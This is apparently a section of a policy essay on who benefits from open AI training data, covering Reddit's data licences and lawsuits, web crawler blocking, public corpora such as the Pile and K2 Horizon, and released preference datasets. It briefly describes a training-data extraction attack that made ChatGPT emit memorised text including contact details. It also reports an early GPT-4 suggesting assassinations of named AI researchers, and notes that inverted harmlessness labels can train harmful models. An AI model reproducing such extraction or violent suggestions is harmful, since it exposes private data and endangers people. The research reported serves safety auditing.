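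There is a good case for charging. People who wrote about an addiction or a divorce on Reddit were talking to other Reddit users, and nobody asked them whether a company could train a chatbot on what they wrote. Deleting a comment also did not remove it from copies that others had already downloaded. A licence can require the buyer to delete what users delete. In 2026 a federal judge found that the ability to delete posts lets people speak candidly about mental health, fertility and other sensitive subjects, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of his ruling, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

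But users consented to the licences no more than they had to Pushshift, and Reddit keeps the money. SerpApi (2026), a scraping company that Reddit is suing, complained in a press release that people had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wanted to monetise their posts. SerpApi's own business is copying such pages without paying anyone, so it is poorly placed to speak for users, but it is right that they get nothing. Consent is a strong argument for honouring deletions, whoever holds the data, but a weaker one for letting Reddit sell the data.

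Another argument for charging is that free access subsidised the largest firms. Vincent and colleagues' reasoning supports this, since whoever has the most compute gets the most out of a public archive. A payment from Google returns at least some of that value to Reddit.

The money also helps keep Reddit running. If people ask a chatbot trained on Reddit, fewer of them visit the site, see its advertisements and write new answers. Sixty million dollars was about 7 per cent of Reddit's revenue in 2023 and about two-thirds of its loss that year, so it was a substantial help to a company that had not yet made an annual profit. It did less for the volunteer moderators who run the communities.

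### What a price does to entry

If Reddit offered every developer the deal that Google reportedly got, a year's licence would cost $60 million, adding 3 per cent to the bill for a developer spending $2 billion on a new frontier model. If that developer had 100 million paying customers, the licence would cost 60 cents per customer. The price doesn't rise with use, so the cost per customer would fall as the developer gained customers.

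A start-up that has raised $50 million cannot pay the license fee. Even if it could borrow the money, it would need to recover $1,000 a year from each of 60,000 customers. It can do without the data, look for a substitute, or scrape the site and risk a lawsuit.

A university lab has no customers to pass the cost on to, so even a far smaller fee, say $50,000, comes out of the same grant that pays its students. Unlike a company, the lab also needs permission to share the data so that other researchers can check its results. A seller has good reason to refuse, since anyone who can get a shared copy doesn't need to buy one.

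Charging for a dataset reduces the subsidy to rich developers, because they now pay for what they take, but it can widen their lead over poor ones. The earlier toy dataset is worth 10 units of capability to a rich developer and 2 to a poor one. If it costs the equivalent of 3 units, only the rich developer buys it, and the gap in capability widens by 10, compared with 8 if the dataset were free. The same happens at any single price between 2 and 10.

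The seller could avoid this by charging each buyer according to its means, as software firms do with student discounts. Reddit's programme for researchers does something like that. This is harder to do for start-ups, because each contract takes lawyers' time, and a small developer brings in little money while competing with the customers who bring in most of it.

All this assumes that a developer with little money has no good substitute for Reddit's data. If other web text or an openly licensed corpus trains a model equally well, Reddit's price hardly affects entry. Google's payment is only weak evidence that Reddit's data is hard to replace, because Google was also paying for fresh posts to show in its search results and presumably for some protection from lawsuits. These examples show how a price could block entry, but not how many start-ups Reddit's price has stopped.

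### Why early copies keep their value

A company that downloaded Pushshift's files before May 2023 can still train on 18 years of conversation without asking Reddit for anything. Its copy may include posts that users have since deleted. Most of the text dates from before chatbots became popular, so a developer can be fairly sure that people wrote it.

Early copying also helped OpenAI pay for a later licence. It was preparing to train on Reddit comments almost eight years before it signed one. By then it had a product with millions of customers and could pay out of revenue or investors' money. A company founded in 2024 had to find the money before it had a product. In the toy example, if the rich developer copied the data early, it pays nothing and loses nothing when the data is priced, while the poor developer goes without the 2 units that free publication would have given it.

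The advantage fades as the archive ages. A copy that ends in early 2023 is useless for questions about anything later, and the newest posts are a large part of what licensees pay for. Latecomers can also find the old files, because copies that Pushshift gave out before Reddit closed it still circulate on file-sharing networks. But a start-up that trains on those copies takes a legal risk, and potential investors are likely to ask where its data came from.

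### The rest of the web

Reddit was one of the first large sites to charge for its text, but many others shut out AI companies in the same year. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers, or programs that visit and copy pages, that they want to keep out. The researchers collected monthly copies of these files and of the sites' terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site as restricted if its owner completely refused at least one crawler from a list that included those of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two non-profit archives.

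Restricted sites supplied about 1 per cent of the text in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google published the names that site owners needed to block their AI crawlers, and it was fastest among news sites.

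This may not have helped the largest firms, because site owners blocked the developers they had heard of. Among the largest sources in the C4 web dataset, sites holding 25.9 per cent of the text blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Longpre and colleagues conclude that these differences tend to favour less well-known developers.

But sites with 13.3 per cent of that text also shut out Common Crawl, the free web archive from which people build most public corpora, to stop AI companies from getting their pages there. Researchers who use the archive lose those pages too. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite it, many of them unconnected with AI. A company that is refused access can offer to pay, but a non-profit that gives its whole collection away has little to offer, because no site that sells its text would license it to someone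 who passes it on for free.

The refusals apply only to future visits. C4 consists of pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019, so it still contains the text of sites that have since closed. The measure also records only what owners asked for. Robots.txt has no legal force, and the researchers note that most crawlers ignore terms of service, which are harder for software to read. They forecast that another 2 to 4 per cent of the text would become restricted by April 2025. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default on sites that newly signed up, and by then Reddit had gone to court.

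### Reddit against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 4 June 2025. According to the National Law Review, Reddit alleges that Anthropic trained its Claude models on posts, including deleted ones, that it had scraped between December 2021 and October 2024. Reddit sued for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, unfair competition, interference with its contracts with users, and trespass to chattels, which here means burdening Reddit's servers. It did not sue for copyright infringement. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* that Reddit wanted to avoid a pure copyright case because copyright claims are harder to prove.

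Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were copyright claims under other names and that federal copyright law overrode them. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026, which the law firm Crowell & Moring also reports. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) points out that parts of the order read like findings of fact, including a sentence that the two companies "are contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement". Those sentences rest on Reddit's allegations, and the order decided only where the case would be heard. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer described the contract theory as "an allegation of a bargain".

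The next ruling, in September 2026, almost certainly came from a California state court, although the National Law Review (2026) attributes it to a federal district judge and gives the federal case number and the date 19 September. The federal judge had given up the case in March, and Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) places the August argument before Judge Harold E. Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court. The National Law Review also calls Anthropic's motion a demurrer, which asks a judge to throw out claims that would fail even if every allegation were true. Demurrers are still part of California procedure but no longer used in federal courts. Berg (2026), reporting the decision on 21 September, refers to "a San Francisco judge".

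Reddit won most of that round. Its claims for breach of contract, interference and unfair competition go ahead because each involves more than unauthorised copying. Anthropic succeeded against the claims for unjust enrichment and trespass, but Reddit may rewrite and refile them. The judge allowed the interference claim partly because Reddit alleged that Anthropic kept scraping after being told it had no permission. He also relied on Claude's statement that it did not know whether deleted Reddit posts had been removed from its training data. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own training, so the statement may carry little weight at trial. At this stage, Reddit only had to make allegations that could support a valid claim.

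No court has yet decided whether Anthropic broke the law. If Reddit wins on contract, a website will be able to forbid training on text it does not own by putting a clause in its terms. Fair use, which has helped AI companies in cases about books, is a defence to copyright claims but not to contract claims, and universities would have no better defence. Longpre and colleagues found that 45 to 55 per cent of the text in their three corpora came from sites whose terms restrict its use, so the precedent could reach far beyond Reddit. Anthropic would also have to pay for its early copying, though it can now afford to.

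### Reddit against SerpApi and Perplexity

The other lawsuit is about text that companies took from Google's search results. Reddit (2025) alleges that SerpApi and two other scraping companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, disguised their software as human users and opened almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. It also alleges that Perplexity, which sells an AI answer engine, used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit extracts for its answers.

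Google tries to stop such software with a system called SearchGuard, which sets tests that people pass but programs tend to fail. Reddit argues that bypassing SearchGuard breaks the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The defendants replied that SearchGuard can't be a lock if any human visitor can read the same page.

Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected that argument on 31 July 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb, he compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He let Reddit proceed with its claims that both companies bypassed SearchGuard and that SerpApi supplied the tool for doing so, along with a conspiracy claim. He dismissed a further DMCA claim because SearchGuard controls who gets in but doesn't affect what they copy afterwards. He also dismissed the claims for unfair competition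 and unjust enrichment because copyright law overrides them. An unfair competition claim survived in Reddit's San Francisco case, where Reddit alleged that it had a contract with the defendant.

The ruling relied heavily on Reddit's existing licences. Reddit had to show an injury to sue, and Engelmayer accepted that it had plausibly lost income because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence, as other AI companies had done. Reddit also described the conditions in its agreement with Google, including a duty to protect the posts from unauthorised access. Google had brought its own DMCA case against SerpApi in California and lost the first round for lack of such detail. A site that has already licensed its data to one company is therefore in a better position to stop others from taking it without a licence.

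One of the scraping companies has responded with antitrust counterclaims. In a brief defending them, which Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 26 October, the company argues that the posts belong to Reddit's users and that Reddit restricts access to them anticompetitively. The ownership argument may not help much, because Engelmayer had already held that the DMCA protects anyone the bypassing injures, whether or not they own the copyright.

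The competition argument is harder to dismiss, but American courts rarely force a company to share what it has with rivals. The scraper would probably have to show that Reddit dominates a market with no adequate substitute, perhaps the market for human conversation as training material. Reddit has supplied some evidence of this by describing its archive as "invaluable to AI companies". If other forums would serve just as well, Reddit has no monopoly, but it is also less clear that Perplexity would ever have bought a licence.

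## Public text corpora and who can use them

Reddit's price does not keep start-ups out of the market, because they can download trillions of tokens to train on from public corpora that others have already collected and cleaned. Some of that text comes with permission to use it. The harder question is how useful the same free text is to a developer with a few rented chips and to one with a hundred thousand.

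### How people make a corpus

Building a text corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program saves a web page, follows its links to other pages and repeats this for billions of pages. Most corpus builders skip this step and take their pages from Common Crawl, a free archive whose crawler many publishers now block. They then strip away menus, adverts and page code to leave the text.

Corpus builders next filter the text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes this step for the Common Pile, a collection of text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Its builders used small text classifiers to remove documents that were not in English or contained toxic language. A statistical test identified old books with so many scanning errors that the words were improbable. Another program replaced email addresses, phone numbers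 and IP addresses with placeholders.

They also removed near-copies, counting two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 per cent of their 20-word runs. Too much repetition in the training data makes a model worse at predicting text and more likely to memorise what it was trained on. Together, these filtering steps cut the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8. Nearly four-fifths of what they removed was computer code, because they kept only files that were written in one of 15 programming languages and looked educational and well documented.

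The last step is choosing the mix, meaning how often each source appears in training. The team trained a small model on each large source separately, tested it, and found that a source's size had little to do with its quality. Patents made up 36 per cent of the filtered text, but the team used only a quarter of them, so they came to 4 per cent of the training tokens. A collection of scientific papers made up 10 per cent of the text, and the team raised its share to 27 per cent by repeating it six times. An automatic method for choosing the mix did no better than the team's own judgement.

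A developer who downloads the finished corpus gets the results of all these experiments along with the text. That saves a small group far more, relative to its budget, than it saves a large company with its own data team.

### From Common Crawl to K2 Horizon

Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2008, but its raw archive is hard to use without engineers. At the end of 2020, the volunteer research group EleutherAI published the Pile, a ready-made corpus of roughly 300 billion tokens from 22 sources that was much easier to use. Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2.

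Volunteers at EleutherAI made the Pile, a public text corpus, and trained their own models on it, the largest with 20 billion parameters. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had more computing power, took much of the training text for their 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing model from the same corpus. Both companies could have assembled similar text themselves, so the Pile probably saved them some months of work and gave EleutherAI a dataset it could not have bought.

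Later corpora were much larger. The Allen Institute for AI published Dolma, with 3 trillion tokens, in 2023. It then released the OLMo models, including their parameters, data, code and intermediate versions. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, which contained 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots and was about fifty times the size of the Pile.

Dolma and FineWeb carry an open licence, but Kandpal and colleagues point out that it covers only the collection, while the copyright in each document stays with its author. Rights holders have used American copyright law to force takedowns of the Pile. The Common Pile, released in June 2025, was built to test whether anyone could train a good model without these copyright problems.

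The largest fully open release so far is K2 Horizon, a family of six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, announced it on 3 September 2026. Eric Xing, the institute's founder, told Reuters that he wanted to show that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". Cornelißen (2026) reported in the German trade press article *K2 Horizon* that the linked training datasets were still inaccessible the day after the announcement, and that the description of the largest model promised data and code at some future date. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), followed in November and lists 21.6 terabytes of released training data.

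Four of the six models were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion tokens of the project's text are synthetic, meaning that other language models wrote them. The K2 team had two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, solve 250 million maths problems and write out their reasoning. It also had GPT-OSS generate 259 million programming tasks. Most of the answers were not checked. The team reasons that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that the few wrong steps do little harm.

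K2 Horizon also depends on data that its makers did not produce and do not redistribute. *K2-Horizon* lists other organisations' public datasets of web text, code, maths and instructions, which together made about 9.4 trillion tokens available for the training mix. Roughly 80 per cent of those tokens came from Nvidia. Anyone rebuilding the models has to get these datasets from their owners, and future projects will have less data if the owners stop publishing.

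Nvidia has a commercial reason to give data away, since people who train models on it need chips. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with researchers and policy specialists, warns that selective openness can help a dominant firm steer an industry without giving up control. Nvidia may be doing this. But the K2 team still has models, trained on 22 trillion tokens, that it could not have made as cheaply without the free data, and Nvidia cannot take back the copies of that data.

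### Training only on licensed text

In one of two experiments on the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora, so that any difference in scores would come mostly from the text. The Common Pile beat three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test, and it beat the Pile on all but two. FineWeb, which includes unlicensed pages, did best on most tests.

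The Common Pile model came first on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and on ARC, which asks school science questions. It did much worse on tests of everyday common sense such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Other research had found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile has little of this material because people rarely put an open licence on a post about their hobby.

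Licensed papers and government documents can replace Reddit's archive as a source of academic knowledge, but they seem to be a poorer substitute for ordinary people's writing about everyday things. FineWeb has plenty of such writing, so a developer willing to use unlicensed web pages needs Reddit less than one who wants clear permission to use its data.

In a second, larger test, the team trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens, and compared them with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The first Comma model outperformed its rivals, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks and was well ahead on programming. It trailed on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a benchmark of physical common sense. The second was competitive with Llama 2, OLMo and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek,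 even though the team had reached 2 trillion tokens by repeating the first mixture, so the model was trained on some sources 16 times.

These rivals dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests. That result is weak evidence about the effect of licensing, because Qwen3 used about 40 times as much compute as the smaller Comma run. The experiment is good evidence that licensed text can replace unlicensed text at this scale. It is less certain that there is enough licensed text for a much larger model, because the team was already repeating its best sources six times to fill one trillion tokens. The supply is growing, though, and about half of the Common Pile was created after 2020.

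### What more text is worth at different budgets

Vincent and colleagues argued that public information most benefits whoever has the capital to exploit it. Two rules of thumb can quantify this for pretraining text.

The compute needed to train a model is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of operations in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct the model. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of compute gives the best model when there are about 20 tokens per parameter, or *D* = 20*N*. Substituting this into the first formula gives *C* = 120*N*², so *N* = √(*C*/120).

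| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens wanted | Share of a 15-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 1% |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 12% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 41 trillion | 272% |

If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the smallest run in the table costs about $14,000 and the largest about $700 million. A public corpus the size of FineWeb, at 15 trillion tokens, has about 80 times as many tokens as the small developer wants. If volunteers added another 26 trillion tokens, the large developer would have all the text it wants, but the small one would gain nothing. On this arithmetic, enlarging public corpora helps only developers who can use more than about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute at which a run needs more than 15 trillion tokens.

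That is the best argument that open data favours the rich, but it overlooks, among other things, what each developer could collect on its own. The large developer can crawl the web itself, and the best-known ones do. If it already has the extra 26 trillion tokens, it gains nothing from their publication. The small developer could never have crawled and filtered even the first 15 trillion, so having a public corpus at all matters much more to it than the corpus's size.

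A shortage of text also limits the large developer less than the table suggests. It could train on the 15 trillion tokens 2.7 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, although the benefit of further passes fell quickly. Publishing more tokens would therefore help the large developer, but probably only a little.

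The 20-token rule is out of date for small models, too. It minimises the compute used in training but doesn't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects millions of users, or wants the model to fit on a phone, does better to train a smaller model for longer. K2 Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, about 5,800 per parameter. Under the 20-token rule, the same compute would have trained a model 17 times larger on a seventeenth of the text.

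If we redo the example at 5,800 tokens per parameter, the developer with 10²² FLOP would train a model of about half a billion parameters on 3.1 trillion tokens, still only a fifth of the corpus. But a developer with 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP could use all 15 trillion. At the prices above, that costs around $320,000, which a good university group or a start-up could afford. More text therefore helps many organisations that are far from the frontier, as long as they are content with small models.

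Finally, tokens vary in quality, which the formulas don't account for. In the Common Pile experiment, models with the same design, trained on the same number of tokens, got quite different scores depending on the corpus. The K2 team rated 6.75 trillion tokens of web text for quality and placed only 28 per cent in its top two tiers. A free corpus of well-chosen text can be more useful to a small developer than a much larger corpus of lower-quality text.

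But the best choice of text depends on the size of the model. The K2 team found that maths and instruction data help small models quickly and then stop helping, while ordinary web text becomes more useful as models grow. The team projected that, of three candidate mixes, the one that did best in trials with 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at 32 billion. The predicted difference between best and worst at that size was only about two points on an average of tests, so a small group that copied the wrong mix would not lose much. Still, the finding suggests that large developers benefit relatively more from published web pages, and small ones from published worked maths solutions.

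Public corpora probably help most the organisations that can afford training runs in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars but have no crawler of their own. EleutherAI and the Allen Institute were in that position, and so is the institute in Abu Dhabi, although it has far more money.

### The distance to the best models

Fully open models used to be well behind. In 2025, the first Comma model matched Llama, which was by then more than two years old. K2 Horizon is much closer to the front. *K2-Horizon* reports that, compared with four open-weight models from about the same time, its largest model comes first or second on most tests of programming and of agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task. It does worst on expert-level science. On one test of tool use, it also beat one version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 and came close to another.

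The makers reported those results themselves and chose the rival models, but an outside measurement is consistent with the results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave the largest K2 Horizon model a score of 47 on its general index, 30 points more than the institute's previous model. Artificial Analysis changed the index a few days later, so the score can't be compared with those of newer models.

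OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on the same day as K2 Horizon, so the GPT-5.6 models were no longer its best. If Scott Alexander is right that open-weight models are about six months behind the closed frontier, and if K2 Horizon matches its open-weight rivals, then fully open models are now perhaps six months to a year behind. The gap was larger a year earlier. It could widen again as quickly as it narrowed, because it depends on whether one or two well-funded institutes keep funding such projects.

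The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in scores. By the 6*ND* formula, the K2 Horizon pretraining run that used the most compute was the 32-billion-parameter model's, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 375-billion-parameter model used about half as much, because only 23 billion of its parameters are active for any one token. Both figures are below 1 per cent of the largest compute figure in the table. This fully open project came close to models trained with far more compute partly because its training data included text generated by relatives of some of those models, so its success is weak evidence of what public data could do alone.

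### Downloads, disclosure and the supply chain

Market shares show whether capability has spread. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download history of 851,000 models on Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most comparisons, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody is really using.

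Until late 2022 Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40 and 60 per cent of model downloads. Downloads have since spread across more developers. Among models created in the year to August 2025, individual users with no known affiliation had 34 per cent of downloads, online communities 24 per cent, Chinese organisations 17 per cent and American organisations 16 per cent. Some of this spread is superficial, because many individuals and communities only compress or adapt a large company's model. But when the researchers credited each download to the developer of the original model, the share of developers outside the top 20 still rose from about 20 per cent to more than half. They also see signs that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be concentrating the market again.

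Open data doesn't seem to have caused the use of open models to spread to more developers, since the models' training data became more secret over the same period. In 2022, 79.3 per cent of downloads went to models whose developers disclosed what training data was available, and by 2025 the figure was 39 per cent. Part of the fall comes from a change in what people download. The popular models of 2022 were mostly small programs for sorting and searching text, and companies had less to lose by describing how they made them. Lawsuits probably account for some of the rest, since a company that publishes its corpus reveals whose work it used, and those people might sue.

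Download counts, like other measures of market share, exclude the systems that companies keep private, and Hugging Face does not host the strongest closed models. The study shows, however, that no single company controls which open models people use.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract who supplies, funds or owns whom from more than 13,000 public documents, mainly news articles, press releases and company blogs. The resulting network covers about 9,700 organisations from November 2022 to October 2026. It includes companies that sell training data as well as those that sell chips, computing and models. An organisation has power in such a network if many others depend on it for something scarce.

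The researchers began their searches with 36 large model developers, so the map is densest around those companies and may make them look more central than they are. It also misses private deals. People who download a free corpus such as FineWeb sign no contract and issue no press release, so a map built from announcements includes Google's licence with Reddit but leaves out most of the people who train on public text. The map is therefore more useful for finding who controls scarce inputs than for measuring how widely free ones have spread.

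### Safety research that needed the text

Outsiders can study a model's behaviour without its training data, but they cannot answer some safety questions that way. For example, they cannot tell whether a fluent paragraph is new or copied from private text unless they can search the training data.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used the Pile to measure how often EleutherAI's models reproduce their training text. They gave a model the beginning of each passage from the corpus and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The 6-billion-parameter model did so for 33 per cent of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens, and for 65 per cent when prompted with 450. The researchers had chosen many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile, so these figures overstate the rate for ordinary text. They estimated that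 the model had memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole corpus.

"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested how often models could complete passages from the Pile, the public corpus they were trained on. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of completed passages by about 19 percentage points, and passages with more copies in the corpus were easier to extract. To rule out that the passages were merely easy to guess, the researchers gave the same test to GPT-2, which had trained on other text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for an EleutherAI model of similar size. Without the Pile, nobody outside the developer could have run this comparison. The finding about copies also gave developers a practical reason to remove duplicates, which improves their models' general performance as well. This capabilities externality is modest, since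 good data teams were already removing duplicates.

Researchers can even use public corpora to identify training data that a closed model has memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever. After a while it often began to print other text instead, some of which contained people's contact details. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers combined the Pile, Dolma and two other public corpora into a 9-terabyte collection and searched it for runs of at least 50 tokens that matched ChatGPT's output. With $200 worth of queries, they found more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The true number must be higher, because they could confirm only passages that also appeared in the public corpora.

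The resources needed here are very different from those in the worked example. Searching a corpus takes storage and some patience, while building a stronger model requires paying for training. Bostrom judged openness by whether it draws in more safety work relative to capability work. A public corpus does reasonably well by that standard among people with little compute, who can use it to audit models much larger than any they could train, but people with a great deal of compute mostly use it for training.

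Fully open models let researchers trace an answer back to the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. The tool searches an index of more than 4 trillion tokens of training data for the longest exact matches with the wording of an answer, and shows the user the matching documents within a few seconds. Someone who suspects that the model has invented a fact can check whether the claim was in its training text and where it came from. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same thing from a paraphrase that the search misses.

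Other researchers have trained models on corpora from which they first removed hazardous text, an experiment that requires both the data and the means to train on it. Researchers can also use intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, to see when an ability appears or disappears. In the 3.7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model, scores on one test of general knowledge dropped by about 28 percentage points partway through training and had recovered by the next measurement. The drop was not visible in the training loss, the error figure that developers watch most closely, so a developer who relied on the loss alone could miss a sudden change in what a model can do. The model's checkpoints and logs have been released, and anyone can now search them for the cause of the drop.

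## Preference labels and other data released by safety researchers

A public text corpus helps both people who audit models and people who build them. Safety researchers also publish smaller datasets, such as records of which answers people preferred, and these look harmless by comparison. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) accepted that language models could do harm but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". Alignment is the extent to which an AI system acts as its developer intended. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked on this project at Anthropic. Three years earlier, they had helped write the announcement that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 and its corpus.

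### Anthropic's comparisons of answers

Anthropic hired crowdworkers to chat with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn the workers saw two possible replies. Some asked for help with an ordinary task, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

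The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, and at one stage about 20 of them had produced about 80 per cent of the data. When the researchers labelled a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic did not expect the workers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

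The researchers used the comparisons to train a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores the latest reply in a conversation. For each pair, training adjusts the model's parameters so that the reply the worker preferred scores higher than the other. If two scores differ by Δ, the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring reply is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 73 per cent for a difference of one point and 88 per cent for two. The chatbot then generates many replies, the preference model scores them in place of a person, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

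Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests of knowledge and reasoning that gave no worked examples, and left their scores about the same on tests that did. It also made models that Anthropic had already trained on code better at programming. Only the smaller models, below about 10 billion parameters, lost ability. The paper concluded that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". If that is right, publishing data for teaching alignment means publishing data for teaching a capability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could object to it.

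The helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflict. A preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other, and chatbots trained only to be helpful were much easier to misuse. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) quotes a tester of an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only for helpfulness. When he played an activist who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named them. Anthropic published its helpfulness data with the paper in April 2022 and promised to release the harmlessness data later, so outsiders first got the part with more commercial value and more potential for misuse.

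The harmlessness data can be misused more directly. The workers picked the more harmful reply each time, so a developer must reverse their choices to train a harmless model but can use them unchanged to train a harmful one. Bai and colleagues mention this possibility a page after saying that no argument from harm applies to alignment data. They add that it had already happened by accident, when a bug reversed the sign of the reward in an experiment with GPT-2.

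### Who used the comparisons

Preference data can make up for a shortage of compute to a degree that web text can't. On the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for the preference model's accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P*/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D*/80,000)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. The coefficient for data is about twice the one for parameters, so ten times as many comparisons improve the model as much as roughly 140 times as many parameters. The formula fits one dataset, and the researchers saw much less regular trends on another, but it suggests that a small group with a model to train gains a lot from being given labels.

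The leading companies needed Anthropic's preference data least. OpenAI had already collected its own comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic reused its helpfulness data in *Constitutional AI* (2022) but replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements. If each comparison cost a dollar to collect (an illustrative figure), the whole set would cost about $160,000, which a large company could easily afford but most university groups could not. Those groups would also have needed a 52-billion-parameter model for the workers to talk to.

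In 2023 Stanford researchers used the dialogues to test direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested it on a small model that EleutherAI had trained on the Pile. The method is simpler and cheaper than ordinary RLHF, so small developers adopted it quickly, and Meta, one of the richest developers, used it for Llama 3. A safety dataset had therefore helped academics find a better way of making products.

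### OpenAI's labels for single steps

OpenAI's May 2023 release was even more clearly useful for capability. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared rewarding a model for reaching the right answer (outcome supervision) with rewarding it for each correct step (process supervision). The paper favoured process supervision partly for safety, because a model rewarded only for answers may learn to get them by bad reasoning, and a person can check a chain of approved steps more easily. Ilya Sutskever, one of the researchers, had thought in 2016 that it was fine not to share the science as OpenAI got closer to building AI.

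OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition-style problems from MATH, a public test set, and asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75 per cent of 30 trial questions. In that phase, they stopped at the first mistake in each solution. The team published 1,085,590 labels and named the dataset PRM800K because roughly 800,000 remained after quality checks and unfinished work were removed.

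The team mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that its current best reward model rated highly, because labeling obviously absurd steps does little to improve a reward model. It collected most of the labels in ten rounds, retraining the reward model between rounds and using the new version to choose the next batch. In a smaller experiment, choosing examples this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

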